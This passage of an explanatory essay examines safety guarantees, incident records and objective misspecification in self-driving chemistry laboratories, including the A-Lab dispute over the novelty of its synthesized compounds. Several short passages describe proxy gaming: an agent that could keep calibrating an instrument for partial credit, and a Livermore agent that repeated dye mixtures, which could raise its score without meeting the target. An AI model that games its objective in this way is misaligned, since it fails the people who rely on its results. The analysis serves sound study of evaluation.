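The physical tests come mainly from robotics. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt, then new, to the controllers of small flying robots. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a controller that balances a real pendulum upright, and none of their 30 experiments was unsafe. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) used a slope-based method to tune the steering of a self-driving test vehicle, which stayed on the track and met its other safety constraints.

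These results show that the methods can explore enough to be useful on real machines, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if the 30 pendulum experiments were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

There may be no published count of violations from a safe optimizer running a chemistry laboratory by itself. The closest result in chemistry is second-hand. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study in which safe optimization reduced constraint violations by about 80 per cent while tuning an isotope-separation process. That is a substantial improvement, but about a fifth of the violations remained, and their number can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

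### Experiments that fail harmlessly

Many unknown constraints in a laboratory concern feasibility rather than safety. For example, a sampling needle may become blocked, or a molecule may prove impossible to make. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studies optimizers that learn these constraints during a campaign and weigh how promising an experiment looks against how likely it is to fail. It tests them on mathematical functions and on two problems based on earlier studies, one about perovskite materials that might be unstable and one about drug candidates that might be too hard to synthesize.

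A simple version of the idea multiplies a candidate's expected improvement by the probability that the experiment will give a measurable result. In the earlier example from the vial laboratory, a remote candidate had an expected improvement of 1.6 points and a nearby one 1.1. If the probability is 40 per cent for the remote candidate and 90 per cent for the nearby one, their scores become 0.64 and 0.99, and the optimizer switches to the nearby one.

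A constrained optimizer might choose an experiment with a 60 per cent chance of failure if the potential gain were large enough. This is sensible when failure means a blocked needle, but not when it means a burst vial. Fiedler and colleagues distinguish constrained optimization, which only has to find a good answer that satisfies the constraints, from safe optimization, which has to satisfy them at every step. A laboratory should check which kind it has before relying on the constraints to prevent dangerous experiments.

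Tian, Zuniga and colleagues observe, in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, that the best design typically lies on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs, so an optimizer that avoids the boundary altogether could miss it. If the yield keeps rising with temperature until the vial bursts, a good optimizer will run many of its experiments just below the bursting temperature, where an error in the model matters most.

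### How δ adds up

A failure probability that seems small for one campaign can become large over a year. Suppose the laboratory runs 20 independent campaigns and each fails at the full permitted rate of 5 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. With one such campaign a week, it reaches 93 per cent within a year. The real risk could be much lower, because δ is a ceiling, but the guarantee by itself doesn't rule out these figures.

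The laboratory can instead set a total failure probability for the year and divide it among its campaigns. To keep the chance of any failure in 20 campaigns below 5 per cent, it can set δ to 0.25 per cent for each, even if the campaigns are not independent. In the formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, with R equal to √λ and no data yet, lowering δ from 5 to 0.25 per cent raises the second term of the multiplier from 2.45 to 3.46. If the bound on the norm is 10, the whole multiplier rises only from about 12.4 to 13.5.

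Reducing δ has little downside because it protects only against unlucky noise. If all 20 campaigns use the same over-smooth kernel, they share an error that no choice of δ will fix.

Guarantees also differ in what their failure probability covers. Sui and colleagues' δ covers all the experiments in a campaign together, whereas *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration separately. If each of 50 experiments had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the campaign would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure. Tokmak and colleagues' method combines two allowances, which their published settings put at 10 per cent for a norm estimate that is too low and 1 per cent for noise. The guaranteed probability of a safe campaign is therefore 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. Their estimates did better than that in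 testing, but a safety officer who saw only the 1 per cent would think the guarantee was stronger than it is.

Each separate constraint also uses up part of the total failure probability allowed. If the laboratory learns limits on pressure, temperature and gas release, and permits a 5 per cent failure rate for each, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 15 per cent.

### When the guarantee justifies unsupervised running

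Letting a safe optimizer run alone is easiest to justify when the laboratory can tolerate a breach. If the worst outcome is a ruined sample, a 5 per cent chance of a breach per campaign may be better than paying a chemist to approve every vial. The chemist can then choose the multiplier from experience, as long as nobody describes the result as a guarantee.

If a vial could burst and injure someone, the learned constraint should not be the only protection. A blast shield, a small reaction volume or a barrier function on the heater can limit the harm without relying on the optimizer's model. Safe optimization then reduces how often the laboratory needs that protection. It can justify removing the chemist's check on pressure if the bounds on slope and noise come from measurements or known chemistry, someone has tested the seed, and the gauge is checked on a schedule. The selector's added authority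 should cover only the reaction those bounds were established for, since new reagents could invalidate all of them.

The guarantee covers only the constraints that someone has specified. An optimizer that keeps pressure below its limit could still choose conditions that produce a toxic gas, unless the chemist has also added a limit on that gas and a sensor to measure it.

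## What incident records can show

A record of past runs can reveal hazards that nobody thought to specify. If a reaction gives off a toxic gas and someone falls ill, that is an incident even if the optimizer's model didn't include the gas. *Safe-SDL* requires an incident-free record of "typically hundreds of successful operations" before a system moves up to bounded autonomy. Whether hundreds are enough depends on how serious an incident could be and on who was checking the experiments.

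### What to write down

An incident is an event that caused harm, damage or a breach of limits, and a near miss is an event that could have done so but didn't, because of a safeguard or luck. Laboratories define these terms differently. *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting*, guidance from the University of California, Santa Barbara, counts minor injuries as near misses, though they are incidents under the definition above. Two laboratories with identical accidents could therefore report different incident rates.

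A log of incidents alone leaves out most of what a safety officer needs.

| Entry | Example in the vial laboratory | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The optimizer asks for two hours at 118 °C | How often the selector asks for something dangerous |
| Approval or rejection | The chemist rejects the proposal | How much of the safety came from the chemist |
| Refusal | The software blocks 1 millilitre of peroxide | How much came from the fixed limits |
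| Override | A technician silences a pressure alarm and carries on | Whether the limits were in force |
| Near miss | The pressure stops rising just below the vial's limit | How close the laboratory came to an accident |
| Incident | A vial bursts | How much harm occurred |

The log must also record each event's severity, the versions of the selector and limits in force at the time, and the number of runs or operating hours in which an incident could have happened. This last figure, the exposure, is needed to calculate an incident rate, since two burst vials in 100 runs is a much higher rate than two in 100,000.

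Many errors are caught before they reach the equipment, so a log that starts with the robot's first movement would miss them. AutoLabs, for example, can check its own instructions several times before a person reviews them, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

A detailed log also helps people find the cause of a fault. Delley and colleagues store the modelled state of the equipment before, during and after each block of commands, together with video and a line-by-line record of what ran. In one test, each step should have halved the concentration of a dye, but most dyes became only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker. The agent attributed this to poor mixing. An operator compared the side-view video with the log and found that the tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where undiluted dye had settled.

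*Safe-SDL* proposes measures that a laboratory could calculate from its log. Suppose the vial laboratory runs 1,000 vials in a month, at five an hour.

- **Incident rate** is the number of incidents per operating hour, sorted by severity. Two burst vials in 200 hours give 0.01 per hour.
- **False positive rate** is the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags. If it flags 49 of 980 safe proposals, the rate is 5 per cent.
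- **Intervention latency** is the time from detecting a hazard to starting to act on it, such as the 12 seconds between a pressure alarm and the heater switching off.
- **Coverage** is the share of the intended operating space that the system can run safely. If the chemist wants to search from 40 to 120 °C but only temperatures up to 80 °C are safe, coverage is half.

Incident rate, false alarms and latency need to be read together. The laboratory could reduce its incident rate by refusing every hot vial, but it would then have more false alarms. Latency can also look excellent in a laboratory with poor sensors, because it is measured only from when the hazard is detected.

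### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every run has the same unknown chance p of an incident, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without an incident, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the incident rate is 1 per cent. A laboratory with a true rate of 1 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a record, and one with a higher rate would have a smaller chance.

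| Clean runs | Upper bound on the incident rate | Time needed at 50 runs a day | What the bound still allows at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 days | Three incidents every two days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days | One every two days |
| 900 | 0.33% | 18 days | One every six days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 600 days | One every 200 days |

"Hundreds of successful operations" therefore can't rule out an incident every few days. That may be acceptable if an incident means a spoiled sample, but not if it means a burst vial. The standard would be weaker still if "operation" meant a single transfer of liquid. If each vial takes ten operations, 300 clean operations amount to 30 vials, and the bound is about 10 per cent per vial.

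A single incident raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The laboratory would then need about 47,000 runs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 950 days instead of 600.

Some laboratories can collect runs much faster. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in 2026 that PoLARIS, a platform that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny droplets, completed 120 experiments in 12 hours. At that pace, 30,000 experiments would take 125 days of continuous work.

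The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

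Measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 failures. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, recording that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. If 1 per cent of vials in the vial laboratory block the sampling needle, measuring that rate to the same precision would take about 9,600 vials, or 192 days.

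Kalra and Paddock could not use data from a mass fleet, because they were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Strigini (2025) made this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replying to Derek Jones, a software engineer. Jones had calculated on a system safety mailing list that 100,000 cars, rather than 100, could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years by driving an hour a day. Similarly, twenty identical vial laboratories could complete 30,000 unsupervised runs in a month, but only if someone had already let all twenty run unsupervised.

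### Combining the record with earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts about the next period of operation. In the simplest case of their formula, counting runs instead of hours,

chance that the next t runs are clean = (b + n) / (b + n + t)

In this formula, n is the number of clean runs so far, and b is the earlier evidence, expressed as an equivalent number of clean runs. With no earlier evidence, b is 0, and after 300 clean vials the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 300/600, or one half. On the same assumption, the chance of 2,700 more clean vials, about two months' work, is 10 per cent.

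Now suppose that calorimetry, tests of the heater's limits and long experience with the reaction justify setting b at 10,000. Before the laboratory runs any vials, the chance that 300 will all be clean is 97.1 per cent. After 300 clean vials, the chance for the next 300 is 97.2 per cent. Almost all the confidence came from the earlier evidence, and the clean record added about a tenth of a percentage point.

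A laboratory therefore can't get strong assurance by combining a vague belief with a few hundred runs. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must hold roughly that belief before testing begins. They insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

According to Strigini, his group later applied this reasoning to the problem Kalra and Paddock had posed, since nobody would put a car on the road without taking precautions first. The group also studied what happens when the car or its use changes. It found that strong claims remained hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depended heavily on confidence beforehand.

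The limit on what a laboratory can prove depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other authors had wrongly credited them with fixed numerical limits. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is accurate.

### Runs that share a fault

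The 3/n rule treats runs as independent, but runs in a laboratory usually share reagents, equipment and a plan. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a campaign of 384 automated experiments that an AI system planned and chemists adjusted. The expected reaction failed because two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. This was a scientific failure, not a safety incident, but a shared hazard could affect hundreds of runs in the same way.

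Clean runs can be just as repetitive. Suppose the vial laboratory's 300 clean runs came from six campaigns of 50, each with its own batch of catalyst. If a batch is either safe for all 50 vials or dangerous for all of them, the laboratory has run only six independent tests. The upper bound on the chance that a batch is dangerous is then 39 per cent.

Most cases lie between these extremes. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs in each campaign and r is the correlation between them. With m = 50 and r = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 51 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 to about 6 per cent. The laboratory would have to estimate r, which is difficult when it has seen no incidents.

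### New conditions and new versions

The rule also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but an optimizer moves towards better conditions. Suppose 250 of the 300 clean vials ran below 70 °C and 50 ran above it, and the optimizer now finds that yield rises with temperature. Only the 50 hot vials are much help in predicting the coming month's results, and on their own they give a bound of about 6 per cent. A record should therefore include the runs' operating conditions as well as their number.

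Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. They knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

Changing the software creates a related problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time afterwards. If the vial laboratory replaces its optimizer after run 280, the new version has 20 clean runs at run 300, not 300. The laboratory can claim more only if it shows that the change could not have affected safety. Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change, but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

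### Minor events and severe ones

Minor events are common enough to count but may reveal little about severe ones. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. An analysis cited by Kalra and Paddock found that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damage property, but it could not compare injuries or deaths.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Many crashes aren't fatal because of seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars would still have. On his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

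A laboratory can use this idea by testing each layer of protection separately. Suppose the vial laboratory runs 300 vials without a burst, then deliberately bursts 300 more behind a blast shield, and no fragments escape. Each result puts an upper bound of 1 per cent on that layer's failure rate. If the shield works as well in real bursts as in the tests, fragments will reach a person in fewer than 1 per cent of 1 per cent of runs, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 600 vials instead of 30,000, but confidence in the combined bound is only about 90 per cent because either bound could be wrong.

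The shortcut works only for injuries that begin with a burst. Even a thousand blocked needles would provide no evidence about injuries from toxic gas, and neither would the shield.

### Unreported events

In incident records, a run with an unreported incident looks the same as a safe run. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States, but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. If laboratory staff also report only half of all incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate after n runs with no reported incident doubles to about 6/n, or 2 per cent for 300 runs.

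The rules can make underreporting worse. *Safe-SDL* would automatically reduce a system's autonomy after an incident, which is prudent but gives a researcher with a deadline a reason not to mention a cracked vial. It also recommends that laboratories use near misses to improve and not to assign blame. Automatic logs miss anything that no sensor measures, but they rely less on people's honesty, especially if nobody can alter them afterwards. *Safe-SDL* specifies signed logs for this reason.

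### Records made under human approval

When a chemist approves every vial, the incident rate measures the chemist and the optimizer together. If p is now the share of proposals that would cause an incident, and c is still the chemist's catch rate, then

incident rate per proposal = p × (1 − c)

Suppose the optimizer makes 300 proposals and no incident follows, so the incident rate is below 1 per cent. If the chemist catches 95 per cent of dangerous proposals, the share of proposals that are dangerous could still be as high as 0.01/0.05, or 20 per cent. Removing the chemist could then lead to ten incidents a day.

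Counting rejected proposals considerably narrows the estimate of how often the selector proposes a dangerous experiment. If the chemist rejected ten of the 300 proposals as dangerous, and was right each time, at least 3.3 per cent of the proposals were dangerous. Without the chemist, the laboratory could expect an incident on most days. The count omits dangerous proposals that the chemist missed, so the laboratory also needs to measure what share of them the chemist catches.

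Some of the rejections will have been overcautious. Kalra and Paddock note that when a safety driver takes the wheel of an autonomous car, developers can analyse the event afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed. The vial laboratory could similarly calculate or simulate the pressure for each rejected proposal. If only four of the ten vials would have burst, the known rate falls to 1.3 per cent, or about two incidents every three days.

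The chemist's rejections also leave a gap in the data. If the chemist always refuses to heat vials above 110 °C, the log contains no runs at those temperatures. An optimizer that doesn't need approval could run experiments there on its first night.

### Known incidents in self-driving laboratories

Published evidence about real incidents is thin. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds that it says laboratories have reported:

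- reactions that released more heat than the equipment could remove, under conditions an AI had recommended
- robot collisions caused by incomplete maps of the workspace or blocked sensors
- misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures
- departures from protocol that compromised containment in biological experiments

It attributes the incidents mostly to poorly specified operating limits, missing sensors and inadequate checks of AI-written procedures. But it does not name the laboratories or give the number of incidents, their severity or the number of runs without one. The list is useful for deciding what to guard against, but not for estimating how often incidents occur.

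The faults reported at named laboratories are minor. Sisson mentions spilled samples at the A-Lab, as well as jams and shortages. Delley and colleagues describe a communication failure that interrupted a run on its fourth dye, after which the system resumed where it had stopped. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns that accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

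Self-driving laboratories may have no shared scheme for reporting incidents. *Safe-SDL* calls for an international one, like those in aviation and nuclear power, with anonymous reports to protect unpublished research. General databases of AI failures are a poor substitute. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database because companies without a common record kept repeating one another's mistakes. However, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that this database and its main counterpart draw mostly on news and trade media. Such outlets are unlikely to cover small laboratory accidents, such as a vial bursting overnight.

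Reporting is also a long-standing problem in ordinary laboratories. APLU, an association of American public universities, reproduces a 2014 recommendation from the National Research Council for a central, anonymous system for reporting incidents and near misses in academic laboratories. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* says the data needed to understand the hazards in these laboratories are still lacking. Kalra and Paddock could compare autonomous cars with human drivers because the United States counts road deaths and miles driven. Laboratory directors have no comparable figures for chemists working by hand, so they cannot tell whether a self-driving laboratory with incidents in fewer than 1 per cent of runs is safer.

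## Why a good optimization record says little about the objective

An incident log, despite its gaps, counts things people care about directly, such as burst vials, but an optimization record measures only the quantity that someone chose for the selector to maximise. Suppose the optimizer in the vial laboratory has raised the yield from 60 to 88 per cent in a month. This is good evidence that it can raise yields, but almost no evidence that yield was the right thing to raise, which also matters when deciding whether to give the optimizer more authority.

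The argument has four steps:

1. The scores in the record come from the selector's own objective.
2. A flawed objective and a sound one can rank all the conditions tried so far in the same order.
3. If they do, the record is equally likely whether the objective is flawed or sound, so it favours neither.
4. Further optimization tends to move towards conditions where the two rankings differ.

A month of rising yields is therefore compatible with a sharp fall, in the very next experiment, in what the laboratory actually wants.

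### Four conditions in the vial laboratory

Suppose the company must purify the product, and each percentage point of impurity costs as much as losing three points of yield. The true value of a result is then the yield minus three times the impurity.

| Condition | Yield | Impurity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 57 |
| B | 75 | 2 | 69 |
| C | 88 | 3 | 79 |
| D | 94 | 20 | 34 |

The optimizer has tried A, B and C. Yield and true value both rise from A to C, so an optimizer with the right objective would rank them in the same order. D has the highest yield, so it is the point a yield optimizer is designed to find, but its true value is lower than that of A, where the campaign began.

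Measuring the impurity in the first three vials would have given little warning. It rose by one point with each vial, and if that trend had continued, D would have had an impurity of 4 and a true value of 82, the best yet. A chemist who knew about the impurity and how much it lowered the true value might well have approved D.

The first three results also cannot show how much impurity matters. Let w be the number of points of yield needed to offset one point of impurity. A, B and C keep the same order for every w below 13, so their results fit an objective that ignores impurity (w = 0), the company's real objective (w = 3) and one four times as strict (w = 12). D is the best of the four conditions when w = 0 and the worst when w is 3 or 12. C beats D for every w above about 0.35.

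Running D might not expose the mistake either. If the log contains only yields, D is recorded as 94 per cent and the optimization record looks even better. To find the mistake, someone has to measure the impurity at D.

### Why the odds do not move

Bayes' rule makes the third step exact. Let F mean that the objective omits something important, S that it is sound, and R the record of conditions and yields. Then

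P(F | R) / P(S | R) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(R | F) / P(R | S)]

The first term on the right is the odds before the campaign, and the second is the factor by which the record should change them. The yields depend on the chemistry, and the optimizer's choices depend only on the yields. Whether the company also cares about impurity affects neither, so R is equally likely under F and S, and the second term is 1. If the chemist initially saw a 20 per cent chance that yield omits something important, that chance should still be 20 per cent after the campaign, however many vials it runs.

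In practice the term may not be exactly 1. For example, a reported yield of 130 per cent would reveal a measurement fault. A campaign that ran to the end is also mild evidence that there was no tar in the vials, if the chemist would have stopped it on seeing any. But that evidence comes from the chemist's inspection of the vials, and the yields add nothing to it.

A better optimizer doesn't help, because it will find D sooner. Comparing how quickly different selectors reach a high score doesn't reveal this problem either. In a small real case, the Livermore agent repeated dye mixtures, which could improve its score without bringing the colour any closer to the target.

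### The theory of omitted attributes

The fourth step needs more support, because an optimizer with an incomplete objective does not always produce a bad outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when it must do so. In the paper's model, a person's utility U(s) depends on L attributes of the world, but the person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of them, with J < L. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits the possible states. C increases with every attribute, so reducing one leaves room to increase another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i.

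Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the sum of the squares of the four values cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

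Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the utility rise together up to the midpoint, as yield and true value do from A to C. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the utility falls below its starting value.

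The zeros in the last row follow from the first theorem. If the optimization settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further, which would let it raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher.

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Pick any level of utility u, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy to its limit will eventually bring utility down to u or below. This holds for every continuous proxy that always rewards more of the attributes it mentions, if and only if the set

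{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. For this set, compact means closed and bounded: no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the person remains at least as well off as u. Endless gains in the proxy then cannot make up for endless losses elsewhere.

The vial laboratory only partly fits these conditions. Impurity cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the loss has a limit. Lowering purity doesn't always raise yield, since overheating a reaction can reduce both. A campaign of 50 vials also stops well short of complete optimization. The theorems therefore don't prove that the optimizer will reach D, but they do show that nothing in a yield objective prevents it from sacrificing purity wherever doing so raises yield.

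Errors smaller than a complete omission can also be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give some credit for a step on the way to the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Under the flawed objective, waiting at the intermediate step earns an average of M/20, which is enough to make waiting there forever the best policy. By the same logic, a laboratory agent whose written objective gave a little credit for calibrating the instrument could keep calibrating it instead of running experiments.

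One remedy is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimization power for this reason. A budget cap is a crude way to do this. If the money had run out after C, the laboratory would have kept a process worth 79, but nobody could have known from the yields to set the cap there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour revising the objective during the work. They show that, in theory, a person who changes the proxy at regular intervals, based on the current state of the world, can keep gaining utility even under adversarial assumptions. The chemist could similarly check purity, waste and catalyst residue after every ten vials and adjust the objective. Choosing the interval is difficult because the whole loss in the example happens in one step, from C to D.

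### Objectives that behaviour cannot separate

Inferring a person's objective from their behaviour raises a version of the same problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of data. Demonstrations cannot separate two reward functions that lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts reward functions into groups such that a given kind of behaviour can reveal the group but not the function within it.

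In the vial laboratory, every weight on impurity from 0 up to 13 belongs to one such group if the only evidence is the ranking of A, B and C. The ambiguity is harmless if all the objectives in a group lead to the same outcome in use. If the optimizer may choose only among A, B and C, it chooses C under every one of those weights, so the chemist doesn't need to know which is right. Once D is available, the optimizer's choice depends on the weight.

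An objective can therefore be good enough for one search space and wrong for a slightly larger one. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants to widen the selector's temperature range because of its good record, since that record comes from the old range.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The best-documented dispute over how a self-driving laboratory scored its own results concerns the A-Lab at Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 per cent) in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed compounds, and were missing from the main database of crystal structures known from experiment. The group knew of no earlier reports of synthesis for 52 of the targets.

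The laboratory measured success with X-rays. Each kind of crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, producing its own pattern of peaks. A neural network predicted which compounds were present in a powder. A second program then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the predicted crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the laboratory counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise, the selector tried another recipe.

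The selector's objective was thus the target's share of the powder, as estimated by the laboratory's own software. The refinement program's objective was to make the two patterns match. A close match can still identify the wrong crystal, because different crystals sometimes give the same pattern.

Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, considered 43 materials, including two that the Berkeley group had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. The laboratory had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. In 35 of those, the critics found at least one of four errors:

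- in 24, there was no evidence of the atomic order that was supposed to distinguish the target from a known compound
- in 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly
- in 8, the group had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted
- in 3, the compound was already in the database of known structures

The most common error concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Two metals can occupy separate positions in a repeating pattern, which is called an ordered arrangement, or they can share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered arrangements, because its calculations cannot represent a fraction of an atom. A known compound with randomly mixed metals can therefore have an ordered counterpart in the database that looks like an undiscovered material.

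One target was Mg₃NiO₄, an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel that should have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing, and the spacing of the atoms was what one would expect if magnesium oxide and nickel oxide had mixed in a ratio of three to one, a combination chemists have studied for years. For another target, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead, the calculated X-ray patterns of the "new" compound and a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow are almost identical. X-ray data alone are therefore about equally likely under either explanation, as the yields were in the vial laboratory.

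Leeman and colleagues trace the problem to a testing strategy that looks only for confirmation. Anyone claiming a new material should also check whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants could explain the same data. They acknowledge that they had to reconstruct the measurements for their own refits from published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive.

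### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. He posted further data supporting the claimed compounds and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. Chemistry World (2024) quoted him as saying that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what a person could do outside it. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the compounds contained the right ingredients. That answers only part of the criticism, because a disordered compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions as its ordered version.

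Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* in January 2026. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the claims of novelty, and explained that they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also refitted all the X-ray patterns by hand, this time comparing each target with known compounds that might explain the same peaks. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

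| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The missing target is a compound that the group had mistakenly included in the software's training data. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

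The explanation about novelty is hard to reconcile with the original article, which stated that most of the targets had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, notes that many of them have earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions. The group has a better case on identification. It says a satisfactory fit in each of the 36 successes is possible only if the target is included, though many samples also contain prominent by-products.

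The two sides' figures differ partly because they count different things. The corrected article counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while the critics' main reason for rejecting a claim of discovery is that the product is a known disordered compound. The figure of 36 out of 57 may be about right as a count of chosen compositions made, but the original 41 was badly misleading as a count of materials discovered.

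Heavy optimization did not cause this, since 35 of the original 41 successes came from recipes that software had based on the published literature, before the optimizer proposed any. The A-Lab is therefore evidence for the first three steps of the argument but not for the drift in the fourth. Its score could not separate new compounds from known ones, so counting successes from more recipes would not have shown which compounds were new.

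### When a record does count

The argument proves less than it seems to, because most laboratories know more than what their selector reports. Chemists look into the vials, other groups repeat the experiments, and customers complain about impure products. A record is informative about the objective only if people check the results against something other than that objective, and if the tested conditions include some that plausible alternative objectives would rank differently.

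Suppose another laboratory measures the full value of ten results, chosen from high-yield conditions where a flaw in the objective is likely to show. If yield is a sound objective, all ten will turn out well. If it is flawed, each has a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly, independently of the others, so the probability of ten good results is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Ten good results would therefore reduce the chemist's estimate of the probability that the objective is flawed from 20 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Ten equally careful measurements near A, B and C would leave that estimate at 20 per cent, because flawed and sound objectives agree there.

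Outside judgement of this kind seems uncommon in automated research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83 per cent had released their code but only 38 per cent reported any way to check whether their results were new. Nine ran in a closed loop. In seven of these, the loop only re-ran experiments mechanically, and in an eighth the evidence was the developers' own claim. The ninth, which predates language-model agents, had external validation inside the loop. The survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code, so the 38 per cent is approximate.

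Using the same kind of model as a judge is a poor substitute. Ding and colleagues note that the developers of ChemCrow, a language-model chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

### Testing the objective

A laboratory can look for flaws in its objective instead of waiting for the optimizer to find them. The chemist first writes down several objectives that a reasonable colleague might defend, such as yield minus impurity at different weights, or yield minus the cost of removing leftover catalyst. The laboratory then runs conditions that these objectives are likely to rank differently, within its safety limits, and measures every quantity the objectives include. In the vial laboratory, these conditions are probably the hottest and longest reactions. One vial at D costs at most £16, far less than a factory process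 built around D.

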